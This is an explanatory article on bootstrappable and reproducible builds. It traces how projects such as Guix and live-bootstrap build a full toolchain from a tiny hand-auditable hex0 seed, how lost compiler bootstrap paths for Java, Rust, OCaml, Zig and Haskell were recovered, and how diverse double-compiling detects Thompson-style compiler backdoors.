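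It can even be difficult to find the right version in the repository to compare with a release. The Reproducible Builds project's July report describes VCAligner, a method by Yan Li and colleagues that matches a release to a point in the repository's history by the contents of its files. They tested it on 2,984 Python packages. The usual approach of relying on version labels failed for 15% of them and would have left auditors with more than 10.3 million changes to review. VCAligner reduced this to fewer than 65,000.

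A record of the files the build opened could also have helped. It would have shown the build reading test data before compiling the library, which an ordinary build has no reason to do. Someone would still have had to notice that entry among thousands of others.

All of these checks depend on a difference between what the attacker published and what people reviewed or expected. If Jia Tan had also put the starting lines in the repository, the tarball would have matched it, and a package built from either would have contained the backdoor. Finding it would then have depended much more on people reading the source carefully or noticing strange behaviour in the running program. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the real backdoor by noticing that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual and tracing the delay to xz.

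## From a hand-checkable seed to a C compiler

Rebuilders can get matching hashes even if they all share a compromised tool. A bootstrappable build addresses this weakness. In most such projects, the seed is hex0, a program by Jeremiah Orians. People use it to build a slightly more capable program, then use that one to build the next, and so on up to GCC.

### A program written in digits

hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits and writes one byte for each pair. It skips comments, which start with `#` or `;`, and does nothing else. Hexadecimal has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and then A to F for ten to fifteen, so two of them cover all 256 values that a byte can have.

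The first instruction in hex0's own source, as printed in Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), is `58`. A text file stores the characters 5 and 8 as the numbers 53 and 56. hex0 subtracts 48 from each to get 5 and 8, multiplies the 5 by 16, and adds the 8. It writes the result, 88, as a single byte.

On a 32-bit Intel processor, that byte is the instruction `POP EAX`. It moves the top number from the stack, an area of memory for temporary values, into EAX, one of the processor's registers (small built-in storage slots). When Linux starts a program, it leaves the number of command-line arguments on top of the stack, so this instruction fetches that number.

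Anyone with Intel's manual can decode other instructions in the same way. These three come from an example in Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues' *parts.rst*, a step-by-step guide to the live-bootstrap project:

| Digits | Instruction | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| `39 D3` | `cmp ebx, edx` | `39` means "compare". `D3` is 11 010 011 in binary: 11 means that both values are in registers, 010 is EDX and 011 is EBX. |
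| `74 14` | `je` (jump if equal) | `14` in hexadecimal is 20, so if the two values were equal, the processor skips the next 20 bytes. |
| `83 EB 02` | `sub ebx, 2` | `83` means arithmetic with a small constant, `EB` selects subtraction and EBX, and `02` is the constant. |

hex0's source is a file of such digits with comments, and running hex0 on it produces hex0. The binary therefore contains the same digits as the source, without the spaces and comments. Guix's developers "bless" the binary as source for this reason, according to the manual section Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. This seems fair, because Orians really did write the program as digits, whereas nobody writes GCC's machine code by hand.

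The comments are still a weak point, because most readers rely on them to follow the digits, but no step of the build checks whether they are true. If somebody labelled a harmful instruction `POP EAX`, hex0 would convert it like any other. A careful reader has to decode the digits and compare the result with the comment.

### Why the seed has several sizes

Developers have given the size of the x86 seed as 357, 280, 256 and 186 bytes. Guix adopted hex0 when it was 357 bytes long. In that version the first instruction comes 84 bytes into the file, after a header that tells Linux how to load the program, which leaves 273 bytes for the program itself. stage0-posix's *stage0 posix*, the introduction to Orians's collection of early programs for Linux and similar systems, gives 256 bytes for a later version. The seed has since become smaller still, according to stage0-posix's *Releases*:

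| Release | hex0, 32-bit x86 | hex0, 64-bit x86 | kaem, 32-bit x86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1.6.0 | 357 bytes | 405 bytes | 757 bytes |
| 1.6.0 | 256 | 292 | 640 |
| 1.7.0 | 190 | 292 | 640 |
| 1.8.0 | 181 | 229 | 632 |

The table includes a second seed, kaem, a very simple shell that runs commands from a file. Most published figures leave it out because a person could type the commands instead. However, the patches that added this method to Guix, in Nieuwenhuizen's *The Full Source Bootstrap* (2022), start the build by running kaem, so a strict count for Guix would be about 1,100 bytes. This is still easily small enough to check, and kaem also has commented hex0 source.

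The size also depends on the processor, since each type has its own machine code. In Jeremiah Orians's *stage0-posix release*, the two seeds total 753 bytes on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. The figures of 280 and 186 bytes come from talks and match none of the x86 sizes in the release notes, so the speakers may have quoted them from memory.

### What auditing the seed involves

Orians tells people not to trust his copy of the seed. On a mailing list, Jeremiah Orians (2021), in *Using hex programs*, explained that he could be "an evil genius" who had tampered with the binaries undetectably. If someone did compromise him, he wants the world to find out almost at once, so that attackers have little reason to try. He estimated the time for three ways of checking:

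- Verifying the binaries by hand takes about two days.
- Entering them into a machine by hand, with switches, takes two hours.
- Rebuilding them from the commented digits with standard Linux utilities takes ten seconds. `sed` deletes the comments and `xxd` turns the digits into bytes.

The ten-second rebuild shows that the file matches the digits, but somebody still has to work out what the digits do. The rebuild also relies on `sed`, `xxd`, a shell and an operating system. These are ordinary binaries built with earlier binaries, a dependence the seed is meant to remove. A compromised operating system could show a clean file to anyone who inspects it and run a different one.

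Entering the bytes by hand avoids those tools if the hardware is simple enough. Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) record an April 2026 discussion of steadyhand, a device with buttons, a small display and no processor of its own, for writing bytes into a memory chip. Orians thought it made it feasible to enter a small x86 boot program by hand. But he had found no storage larger than 2 MB that works without built-in software, so someone could enter the seed this way but not the source of something like GCC.

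The programmer Frans Faase has spent years reviewing the early stages, with a grant from June 2024 (NLnet, *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*). Faase's own *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* describes several methods. He first wrote a replacement for hex0 in Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight commands. When he ran it on hex0's commented source, it produced a file identical to the hex0 binary.

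Faase then wrote an emulator, a program that imitates an x86 processor, and included only the instructions that the early stages use. He ran the build inside it to check hex0's code and to see whether the build used any other binary files. The emulator was too slow to compile GNU Mes, a later stage, so he also ran the build on a real machine under `strace`, a Linux utility that records programs' calls to the operating system. He used this record to produce a diagram of every process and source file up to the first build of the TinyCC compiler.

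These checks depended on a JavaScript engine, a C++ compiler and Linux, and an attacker could have compromised any of them. But to fool Faase's first test, the attacker would have had to foresee that somebody would process hex0's source with a Brainfuck program, and make that program produce the same wrong bytes as `xxd`. Agreement between such different tools is much better evidence than getting the same result from `sed` and `xxd` twice. Orians's programs offer a similar check, since a machine with one supported type of processor can build and verify the seeds for all the others.

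An audit of the seed covers only a tiny part of what the build uses. In *Reviewing live-bootstrap*, a talk at a hacker camp, Faase (2025) stressed that the project also depends on a great deal of source above the seed and asked how people could review it. An attacker could put a back door in that source without touching the seed.

A seed can also be long but readable. Pnut, from a group at the Université de Montréal, compiles C into shell script, the language of the Linux command line. Because Pnut can compile itself, its seed is a script that people can read without knowing machine code. With that script, a shell and a few basic utilities, they can build a compiler that produces machine code. The drawback is that the shell and utilities are much larger binaries than hex0. However, builders can run the script in several independently written shells and compare the results.

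### From digits to a first C compiler

The next few programs each remove a chore from programming in digits. In hex0, a programmer who adds one instruction may have to recount the distance of every jump across it. Askayo and colleagues write a similar jump at each level:

| Language | The jump | What the programmer gains |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | `74 14` | Nothing yet. The programmer counts the 20 bytes. |
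| hex1 | `0F84 %b` | hex1 calculates the distance to a place marked with a one-character label. |
| hex2 | `74 !loop_options_done` | Labels can have any length, and hex2 handles several kinds of address. |
| M0 | `je %loop_options_done` | The programmer can give an instruction a name and use that instead of its digits. |

M0 is an assembly language, in which people write instructions by name. Its only keyword, `DEFINE`, lets a programmer make `je` stand for the digits `0F84`. Orians's older project, stage0, has a rule that 70% of programmers should be able to understand all this code, and that its developers must change any code that fails. The rule is an aim rather than a measurement, but it sets a higher standard than building correctly.

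The next program, cc_x86, is written in M0 and compiles a small part of the C language. live-bootstrap uses it only to compile M2-Planet, a compiler for a larger part of C. Up to this point, developers have to write a separate version of each program for each type of processor. M2-Planet can produce code for six types, so most of the source from here on is shared.

M2-Planet then compiles better versions of the earlier tools, including a fuller version of kaem and M1, which does the same job as M0 but works for every supported processor. M2-Planet also compiles itself and other programs, including `sha256sum`, which calculates hashes, so live-bootstrap can now check the binaries it has made against the published values.

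### From Mes to modern GCC

M2-Planet still can't compile ordinary C software. GNU Mes, which the Guix developer Jan Nieuwenhuizen created, provides most of what is missing. It is an interpreter for the programming language Scheme, written in about 5,000 lines of simple C that M2-Planet can compile. MesCC, a more complete C compiler written in Scheme, runs on Mes. MesCC is slow because Mes has to interpret it. live-bootstrap compiles Mes twice because the second copy is faster and has fewer bugs.

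MesCC compiles TinyCC, a small C compiler. MesCC can't handle the standard version, so live-bootstrap uses an old release with 27 patches, and Guix uses one with about 30. The first TinyCC build lacks some features, including support for fractional numbers. live-bootstrap recompiles it three times to add them, then uses the result to compile the latest official TinyCC release.

From here the developers mostly rely on old versions of GNU software that TinyCC can compile. Guix next builds GCC 2.95.3, while live-bootstrap builds GCC 4.0.4. Both need an old GCC because newer ones are partly written in C++, which TinyCC doesn't support. GCC 4.7.4, the last version written in C, can compile C++, so live-bootstrap uses it to build GCC 10.4, which it then uses to build GCC 13.1.

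The route exists partly by luck. GNU's developers could have made GCC require C++ before any version written only in C could compile it, and then this route would not exist. According to Guix's 2023 announcement, developers had already made much of the GNU software reproducible and bootstrappable in the early 1990s, but people later forgot much of the practice. GCC began to require C++ in 2013, and the GNU C library began to require Python in 2018. Guix's developers would like the maintainers of such packages to take responsibility for how people can build them from nothing.

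An archive for a future rebuild would have to keep the source of every intermediate version, including the patches that nobody outside these projects uses, because the seed doesn't contain any of it. If the source of TinyCC or GCC 4.7.4 disappeared, people would have to find another route or write a replacement, even if they still had the latest GCC's source.

### What Guix still takes as given

Guix's original 250 MB of trusted binaries included GCC, the C library, a shell and the basic utilities. *Stage0*, a chapter of the GNU Mes manual, compares these binaries to 250,000 pages full of numbers. Guix estimated that traditional distributions depended on about 550 MB.

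The developers first replaced GCC, the C library and Binutils with Mes, which removed about 120 MB. They then replaced the shell and utilities with Gash and Gash-Utils, which are written in Scheme. Finally, they built Mes from the 357-byte seed instead of downloading it, a change that reached Guix's main branch in 2023.

However, Guix still needs a prebuilt 25 MiB copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to carry out its build instructions. The developers disclose this, and the diagram in their announcement shows Guile in square brackets beneath the seed. The package graph does start from 357 bytes, as they say, but the set of binaries that a user has to trust is about 70,000 times as large.

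Guile runs the build scripts and the early shell and copies files, though it doesn't compile any of these packages. A tampered Guile could change a program while copying it, much as the tampered `strip` in NixOS changed programs while cleaning them up. The developers have been adapting Mes to run Gash. Even if they succeed, Guix will still need the ready-made Guile to unpack archives and run the build as a whole.

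The build also needs a running kernel, the central program of an operating system, which starts other programs and gives them access to files and memory. Guix uses whatever Linux kernel is already on the machine. That kernel is another large binary, and it handles every file the build reads or writes.

### Booting without a ready-made kernel

live-bootstrap can remove this dependency as well. Its default method uses builder-hex0, a tiny boot program by Rick Masters with a hex0 converter built in. It needs the computer's firmware but no operating system. The steps, from Askayo and colleagues' guide, are:

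1. The firmware loads the first stage of builder-hex0 from a disk.
2. The first stage reads the hex0 source of the second stage, converts it into bytes and runs it. The second stage is a very small kernel with its own shell and hex0 converter.
3. This kernel builds the hex0 and kaem seeds from their source, and then runs the chain as far as TinyCC.
4. TinyCC compiles Fiwix, a clone of an early version of Linux that is much simpler than Linux itself. The computer switches to Fiwix.
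5. Under Fiwix, the build continues to GCC 4.0.4, which compiles the Linux kernel, version 4.14.
6. The computer switches to Linux, and the build continues to GCC 13.1.

In this method, builder-hex0 produces the hex0 and kaem seeds, so people no longer have to trust those two binaries, but they have more machine code to check. One version of the second stage had more than 2,400 lines of hex0, including comments, and a kernel is harder to follow than a program that converts digits.

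live-bootstrap needs Fiwix because the second stage of builder-hex0 is too limited to build Linux. Fiwix can barely do it, since the whole build doesn't fit in its memory disk. live-bootstrap therefore compiles the kernel in two parts and deletes intermediate files in between. Until Linux is running, every build uses one processor core and very little memory.

A person still has to prepare the disks on another computer that already has an operating system. The live-bootstrap README describes this as an unsolved problem. The other computer could alter the seed or any source file as it writes them to disk. Someone who prepares the disks on two unrelated machines and compares them would probably notice the change, unless both machines made the same one.

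### Rules against pre-generated files

live-bootstrap aims to create a usable Linux system from source that people can audit and, "wherever possible", that people wrote. Its README calls Guix the furthest along in automating such a bootstrap, but objects that many Guix packages include files that nobody can realistically audit. live-bootstrap excludes:

- any binary except the hex0, kaem and builder-hex0 seeds
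- `configure` scripts and `Makefile.in` files that developers generated in advance with GNU's Autotools
- parsers that developers generated in advance with the programs Bison or Flex
- anything that a package downloads during its own build, if live-bootstrap can't verify it first
- software without a licence that the Free Software Foundation approves

Most of these files are text, so someone could mistake them for source. A `configure` script, which examines a computer before a build, can run to tens of thousands of lines, but Autoconf, one of the Autotools, generates it from a much shorter file that a developer wrote. The shorter file is the source, and the script is closer to a binary, even though it is text.

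The rules make the build much longer, because the generators often depend on themselves. Bison generates parsers, the parts of programs that analyse text, including its own. live-bootstrap therefore builds a first Bison using a parser handwritten in C. It applies that version to a simplified description of Bison's grammar, then to the real one. It also has to build ten versions of Autoconf and nine of the related tool Automake, because each version can build only some of the later ones. In one case the two tools depended on each other, and the developers had to remove a few lines to break the circular dependency.

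These rules might not have stopped the xz attack. The lines that started the backdoor were in one of the files that Autoconf uses as input, so regenerating the `configure` script would have copied them into the new script. A reviewer might also have accepted the fake test files despite the ban on binaries. live-bootstrap avoided the backdoor by using xz 5.4.1, which predates the attack.

### Other processors

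The most complete chains are still for 32-bit x86. Guix also supports 64-bit x86 machines, but it runs the early stages with 32-bit programs, which those machines can execute. When a developer tried to build TinyCC with Mes using only 64-bit programs, one attempt failed with an error and another crashed, according to Guix's *IRC channel logs* from May 2026.

RISC-V was harder because it is newer than the old software in the chain. The first GCC to support RISC-V requires C++, which a simple C compiler can't build, so Ekaitz Zarraga added RISC-V support to a version of GCC 4. Zarraga's *Bootstrapping path discovered for RISC-V 64bit* (2024) announced a route from source to GCC 9, although the Guix version couldn't yet compile C++. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* for June 2026, he described the GCC 4 work as "done" but "probably not great".

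Two developers in the same June discussion had separately made Mes's C compiler work on 64-bit ARM processors. One, aleksi, had drafted a full bootstrap for NixOS on ARM. The other, alganet, had a prototype called abuild that starts from the firmware, without a ready-made kernel, and reaches a version of Mes on four types of processor. Automatic tests confirmed the hashes of the earliest programs, but alganet warned that the new kernels were probably slow and buggy. This work matters for machine learning because some GPU servers now have ARM main processors, and anyone rebuilding their software with an x86 chain must also rely on an x86 machine.

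Faase considers Mes "a bit of overkill" for the gap it fills and is writing a simpler replacement. In June 2026 he reported that someone had used Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to prepare changes to it. The contributor wanted to add the whole chain to Spack, a package manager for supercomputers, because some of its users don't want to rely on particular compilers. The changes let TinyCC compile itself on 64-bit x86 and ARM, and the contributor found a bug in Faase's compiler. The changes are useful, but they put AI-written code in the part of the toolchain that people are supposed to be able to check themselves. This need not weaken the chain as long as the code stays short and somebody reads it.

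### NixOS and StageX

In the bachelor's thesis *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, Jansen (2025) built a NixOS installation from a seed that a person can audit by hand. First, live-bootstrap builds a Linux system and the Nix package manager. Nix then builds its own packages, again starting from a seed. Most of the installation comes from source, but Jansen couldn't yet build some of the compilers in the package collection this way.

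Other people had trouble repeating the work at first. In the forum thread *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, one reader reached a running Linux system before a hash mismatch stopped the build. Jansen had moved a source archive to another website, which changed its hash, and had already corrected the instructions. On the next attempt, the reader's virtual machine couldn't connect to the site that hosts the hex0 seed. Neither failure involved compilers, but either would have stopped someone who couldn't ask Jansen.

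In January 2026, the NixOS developers added a hex0 bootstrap to their official package collection for x86. It replaced the bundle of ready-made programs, including the copy of `strip` that researchers had used to infect almost an entire NixOS installer. Attackers can no longer start from that bundle, but they could still target the seed or the source.

The official version starts with more already in place than Jansen's does. A developer in the NixOS chat channel *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026) listed what it needs besides source: compatible hardware and firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that can carry out Nix's build instructions, and the seed. Jansen's method builds both the kernel and Nix, but it has to start with 32-bit versions and switch to 64-bit ones later.

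Lance Vick, co-founder of StageX, a newer Linux distribution, said in Bressers's podcast *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton* (2026) that StageX builds its entire distribution from a 186-byte seed and that separate builders get identical copies of every binary. He credited Guix as the first to build a major part of a system this way. If two people each check their own seed and all their binaries match, a compromised compiler download can't explain the match, because neither of them used one. The hardware or other software that ran both builds could still share a compromise.

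## Compilers written in their own language

A modern GCC can build software written in C or C++, including Python's standard interpreter. It can't build software in a language whose only compiler is written in that same language, and some machine learning software depends on such languages. Hugging Face's tokenizers library, which splits text into the pieces that a language model processes, is written mostly in Rust, and so is the Rust compiler. People who have rebuilt everything up to GCC still need a Rust compiler, and most would download one.

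### How a language loses its path from source

The first compiler for a new language has to be written in an existing language. Rust's was in OCaml and Go's was in C. Once the new language works well enough, its designers usually rewrite the compiler in it, build the new version with the old one, and stop maintaining the old one. From then on, building each release requires an earlier one. The designers also start using new features in the compiler's source, so early versions can no longer compile it. After some years the original compiler may not build on a current machine, and everyone who wants the language starts from a compiler binary.

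A single new requirement can also block a bootstrapping path. Guix's developers cite the C++ requirement in GCC 4.8 and the Python requirement in version 2.28 of the GNU C library. Python needs a C library to run, so people have to build an older C library first and use it to build Python. Both problems can be solved because the older versions survive, but somebody has to keep them working.

*Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) describes two ways to restore a lost bootstrap path. Developers can search for old versions and forgotten alternatives that still build from source, or they can write a new, simpler compiler for this purpose. At the time, few of the languages that had long relied on their own binaries had been recovered by either method. Courtès credits Guix with being the first to build the Java, Rust and OCaml compilers entirely from source.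 The developers of Zig, a newer language, chose instead to keep a compact binary and make it easy to use anywhere.

### Replaying old versions

Go is an easy case. Its last version written in C was 1.4, from 2014, and its developers document which release can build which. To reach version 1.26, from February 2026, a builder compiles 1.4 with a C compiler, then uses each version to build the next, going through 1.17, 1.20, 1.22, 1.24 and 1.26. This takes six builds, and the builder doesn't have to write any new code. However, Go 1.4 doesn't support 64-bit ARM processors, so the owner of a 64-bit ARM server has to do the early steps on another type of machine or find another compiler.

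Although this route is short, NixOS still started from a prebuilt Go binary in January 2026. A developer had proposed building Go from source instead, but it was unclear whether other developers wanted the change.

Java was much harder, because the standard Java Development Kit had no early version in C to go back to. In 2017 Ricardo Wurmus, a Guix developer, found a route through free replacements that other programmers had written years earlier. Courant and colleagues quote a description of its first steps:

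1. Jikes, a Java compiler written in C++, builds version 0.93 of GNU Classpath, a Java standard library. Jikes can't build any later version.
2. Jikes and Classpath then make it possible to build JamVM, a program that runs compiled Java. The route uses JamVM 1.5.1, because later versions need a Classpath that in turn needs a different Java compiler.
3. These three programs are enough to build an old version of Ant, a tool that many Java projects use for their own builds.

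By 2022 the route extended to version 16 of the official kit. The difficult part was finding old versions of these programs that work together, since each works with only a narrow range of versions of the others. Wurmus didn't have to write a Java compiler.

### A new compiler for Rust

In 2016 John Hodge started mrustc, a second Rust compiler, in C++. It doesn't check how long a program may safely use each piece of memory, which is one of the official compiler's most complicated jobs. That check rejects faulty programs but doesn't change what a correct program does. The official compiler's source has already passed it, so mrustc can translate the source without repeating the check.

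David Tolnay used mrustc, a separate Rust compiler, to build the official Rust compiler from source in 2019. According to Courant and colleagues, mrustc could build Rust 1.39, which could then build 1.40, and so on to 1.56, the newest version at the time. Each build took about three hours on a good machine, so they expected the whole chain to take one or two days.

The replay gets longer whenever mrustc falls behind new Rust releases. In January 2026 mrustc supported Rust 1.74, which left about 20 versions to build before the newest. A participant in the NixOS developers' chat said that work on version 1.90 was under way, but that mrustc was mostly one person's project. A new version of Rust comes out every six weeks, so if Hodge stopped, the chain would grow by eight or nine builds a year. NixOS was also still using a ready-made Rust binary.

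### Camlboot

OCaml's standard compiler, `ocamlc`, produces bytecode, instructions for an interpreter rather than a processor. The interpreter, `ocamlrun`, is written in C, so GCC can build it. But `ocamlc` is written in OCaml, so the source archive has to include a copy already compiled to bytecode. It also includes a precompiled copy of `ocamllex`, which generates lexers, the parts of programs that split text into words and symbols. Courant and colleagues wanted to replace these two binaries for OCaml 4.07.

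A complete OCaml compiler in another language would have taken too long to write, so they divided the work between two simpler programs:

- `interp` is an interpreter that can run nearly all OCaml programs directly from source. It has about 3,000 lines and uses only a small part of OCaml, which they call MiniML.
- `minicomp` is a compiler for MiniML, in about 3,300 lines of Scheme. It produces bytecode for `ocamlrun`.

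Whenever `interp` needed a feature that `minicomp` lacked, they either added it to `minicomp` or rewrote `interp` without it, whichever looked like less work. They left out type checking, which catches mistakes such as adding a number to a piece of text. An OCaml program runs the same way with or without type checking.

They had hoped to run `ocamlc` in the interpreter, but it stores some of its output in whatever format OCaml's own runtime uses for data. `interp` represents data differently, so `ocamlrun` would have crashed on the result. They switched to `ocamlopt`, the official compiler that produces machine code. The part of it that generates code is about ten times as long as `ocamlc`'s, and they had to extend `interp` to handle it. The final build works as follows:

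1. GCC builds `ocamlrun`.
2. `minicomp` translates `interp` into bytecode, which `ocamlrun` can run.
3. `interp` runs the source of `ocamlopt`, which compiles `interp` into machine code. This gives a much faster copy of the interpreter.
4. The faster `interp` runs `ocamlopt` again to compile OCaml's standard library and `ocamlc`.
5. The new `ocamlc` compiles the official source and produces replacements for the ready-made binaries.

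For the lexer tool they wrote a lexer by hand, since `ocamllex` normally generates part of its own source.

Running a compiler in an interpreter is extremely slow. In one test, compiling with `ocamlopt` inside `interp` took 27,500 times as long as with the normal `ocamlopt`. The whole process originally took about 30 hours. Adding the faster copy of `interp` and running several tasks at once reduced this to just under four hours. An ordinary build of OCaml takes less than two minutes.

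Courant and colleagues then compared their compiler with the official one. They first used the official binary to compile its own source and checked that it reproduced itself. Their compiler was a different file, because another compiler had built it, but it came from the same source and so should translate any program in the same way. When they used it to compile the official source, the output matched the official binary bit for bit. The official binary therefore contained no hidden code that had copied itself from one version to the next. This conclusion assumes that the existing binaries from which the chain started were sound, namely GCC and Guile, the Scheme interpreter that ran `minicomp`.

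The final version took less than two months of one person's work, split about equally between the two programs. This excludes earlier versions that the researchers abandoned, and they all knew how to build compilers, but it is still very little effort for recovering a major language.

Keeping Camlboot up to date with OCaml has proved harder. OCaml 4.08 switched to a parser generator that is itself written in OCaml, which would have complicated the bootstrap chain. In the forum thread *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, one of Camlboot's developers says that only the 4.07 version is known to work well, and that experiments with newer versions are mostly unfinished because "no one has set this as one of their priorities in life".

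### Zig's WebAssembly file

In December 2022 Zig's developers deleted the C++ version of their compiler, about 80,000 lines, and replaced it with a file of a few megabytes. The file contains a Zig compiler in WebAssembly, an instruction format that isn't tied to any one type of processor. The build starts with a C compiler, which compiles a small program that converts this file into C. The C compiler then turns that C code into a basic Zig compiler. The basic compiler translates the current Zig source into C, which the C compiler builds into a second Zig compiler, and this one compiles the Zig source again.

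This is convenient because anyone with a C compiler can build Zig in a few steps, on many kinds of machine, without looking for old versions. But people who work on bootstrapping don't consider the file an adequate replacement for the C++ source. No earlier step of the build produces it, so it is a seed, and it is roughly ten thousand times as large as hex0. Converting it into C doesn't help a reader much, since that C is machine-generated and not meant to be read. Anyone with a Zig compiler can regenerate the file from Zig's source and compare the result with the original, but that compiler probably came from an earlier copy of the file. A stricter check would start from the last C++ version and replay each update since then.

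Whether the file counts depends on why people want to rebuild Zig. If every Zig binary disappeared, people could recover the language with the file and a C compiler. But if somebody had hidden a back door in the file, the rebuilt compiler would contain it too. Courant and colleagues admit that the boundary between source and binary is "very blurry" in cases like this, although a few megabytes of machine-generated instructions are clearly not auditable.

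### Haskell's missing path

GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell language, still had no complete path from human-written source in early 2026. Developers have spent years looking for one, and most attempts have started from Hugs, an old Haskell interpreter written in C.

Wurmus's *Bootstrapping Haskell* (2017) explains that Hugs can't simply run GHC because even the earliest versions of GHC contain modules (source files) that depend on each other, which Hugs can't handle. Wurmus therefore tried to use Hugs to run nhc98, another Haskell compiler, and made some progress. nhc98 comes with C files that a Haskell compiler generated. Using them would have made the job easy, but he considered them almost as bad as somebody else's binary.

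Breitner (2023), in *More thoughts on a bootstrappable GHC*, tried to avoid the problem by merging all of GHC's modules into a single file of 680,000 lines. GHC could parse the file, but Breitner stopped before it compiled and concluded that the modules were probably "the least of our worries". Current versions of GHC use many advanced language features that Hugs has never supported. To avoid one of the hardest of these, a builder would have to start with a version from about 2011 or earlier and then work forward.

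In an earlier attempt in 2018, Breitner looked at HBC, a Haskell compiler from the 1990s. Most of it is written in another language, Lazy ML, whose compiler is also written in Lazy ML. A comment in its build instructions reads, "It is impossible to make from scratch."

Wurmus later returned to the problem, this time accepting generated C. Guix's build recipes, in a copy from August 2025, start with GHC 4.08.2 and use it to build 6.0, followed by 6.6, 6.10.4 and 7.0.4. GHC 4.08.2 is built from C files described in the recipe as "the secret sauce" and "presumably the output of previous versions of GHC". Guix also has a chain of newer versions that starts at 7.8.4. The two chains weren't connected in April 2023, according to a comment by the Guix developer Simon Tournier on Breitner's article. Even if someone connects them, the combined chain will start from files that nobody can practically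 read, as Zig's does.

The most promising candidate now is MicroHs, a small Haskell compiler by Lennart Augustsson. It accepts modules that depend on each other and supports many newer features. In January 2026 a developer in the NixOS chat said that Hugs could "barely" run MicroHs and didn't think anyone had yet tried to build GHC with MicroHs. Augustsson is still developing it, and *MicroHs* (Augustsson, 2026) lists a new version from June.

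The forum thread *What's needed to bootstrap GHC with hugs?* describes two remaining obstacles. MicroHs is normally built from generated C too, so it needs its own bootstrap path, perhaps through Hugs. GHC's source also uses low-level operations that only GHC provides, and somebody would have to replace them with slower, ordinary Haskell.

The missing path causes trouble even for people who aren't worried about back doors. One participant in the same thread wanted a modern GHC on a machine with an older type of processor, PowerPC. The newest version that worked there, 7.6.3, was too old to build most later versions, and a bug stopped it from building the ones it should have been able to. Others suggested building the compiler on a different type of machine or having GHC generate C, but both methods need a working GHC somewhere else.

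### What people had to recover

The people who restored these paths already knew how compilers work but mostly lacked practical details, such as which version of Classpath works with which version of JamVM. Guix's recipe for GHC 4.08.2 needs GCC 2.95 and Perl 5.6, both more than twenty years old. It uses the old Perl because newer versions dropped a feature that GHC's build scripts rely on, and according to a comment in the recipe, it is "hard to tell" which lines would need changing. GHC's developers had no reason to record such details when everyone had the right Perl.

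Very few people did the recovery work. Wurmus worked on both Java and Haskell in 2017, Hodge wrote most of mrustc, and Camlboot has three named authors. Some of them could still ask the original developers. For example, Breitner had misunderstood which language HBC was written in, and Augustsson, who wrote it, explained. Someone with the same question in another thirty years would have only the source code to consult.

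The two methods differ greatly in how much they depend on old sources. The Java path would probably fail if the source of Jikes or the right version of Classpath had disappeared, even for someone skilled in modern Java. Writing mrustc and Camlboot required only the source of the target compiler and someone who knew the language well. Writing a new compiler is therefore the better option when archives are incomplete. The effort for Camlboot was also measured before today's coding agents existed. They could shorten the writing, though people would still have to check the result.

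In advice quoted in the Haskell thread, the Bootstrappable Builds project asks the developers of a language with only one compiler to maintain a second, minimal one in a different language. If they routinely use the second compiler to build the main one, they will notice when it stops working. It can stay simple because it doesn't have to be fast. One participant in the thread similarly said of GHC that a bootstrapping path is "next to useless" if it works only once.

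Writing a second implementation also requires more understanding than replaying old versions. Someone can run Go's six builds without learning anything about how Go works, but Courant and colleagues had to decide what every OCaml feature they supported does when a program runs. One feature lets a library refer to a file by a short name before OCaml has loaded that file. OCaml's developers had described it only in terms of what the compiler and linker do, and the first attempt to reproduce it in `interp` failed in some cases. The researchers recommend that developers of other languages also maintain a simple interpreter, because it forces them to work out what a new feature means before they add it.

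## Checking a compiler with a second compiler or a proof

People can also use a second implementation of a language to check the main one. Courant and colleagues checked the official OCaml binary this way, with a technique that Henry Spencer outlined in a very short online post in 1998. Wheeler named the technique diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and tried it on real compilers. It lets people check a compiler they already have without rebuilding everything from a tiny seed, provided they have the compiler's source and another compiler that can translate it.

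### The procedure

Suppose someone has downloaded a compiler, A, and wants to know whether it matches its published source, S. The developers report that they built A by having the compiler compile itself. T is another compiler for the same language, with a different origin. The check has four steps:

1. Compile S with A. The output should be identical to A. If it isn't, the person probably has the wrong source, options or libraries, and has to correct that before going on.
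2. Compile S with T. This gives a new compiler, X.
3. Compile S with X. This gives another compiler, Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If the developers built A with an older release instead, T compiles the older release's source in step 2, and X then compiles S as before.

X and A will almost certainly contain different bits, because T and A generate different instructions, but Y and A can still be identical. Wheeler explains this with a small program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is a binary. X and A both came from S, so if both translations were correct, X and A follow the same rules when they compile something, though one may be slower. Compiling S with X therefore produces the same binary as compiling S with A. The first binary is Y, and step 1 showed that the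 second is A, so Y is identical to A.

Now suppose A contains Thompson's back door. A passes step 1 because it copies the back door into its output. But the back door isn't in S and T doesn't insert it, so neither X nor Y contains it. A has code that Y lacks, so the comparison in step 4 fails.

### What the theorems assume

Wheeler proved that if Y matches A, then A does exactly what S specifies. This would be of little use if honest compilers often failed the comparison, so he also proved that an honest A always matches. For a compiler that compiled itself, the assumptions are:

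| Assumption | Needed to show that a match is good evidence | Needed to show that an honest A matches |
|---|---|---|
| T translates S correctly on the machine where it runs | Yes | Yes |
| S, once correctly compiled, is a compiler that translates S correctly | Yes | No |
| X really is T's output from S | Yes | Yes |
| Y really is X's output from S | Yes | Yes |
| A correct translation does exactly what its source specifies (a definition) | Yes | Yes |
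| The compiler that S describes gives the same output from S every time, on every machine involved | No | Yes |
| The compiler that built A did exactly what its own source specifies | No | Yes |
| A really is that compiler's output from S | No | Yes |

The proof about honest compilers also uses two technical definitions, which bring its total to nine. Both theorems assume that nobody has tampered with the program that compares the files or the copies it reads.

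A match shows that people can find out what A does by reading S. As with other matching builds, it doesn't show that S is harmless.

A mismatch shows that at least one assumption in the right-hand column is false, but not which one. Somebody may have tampered with A, but a compiler bug, random behaviour or a forgotten build option would have the same effect. A might do exactly what S specifies and still differ from Y, for example because someone added unused bytes to the end of the file.

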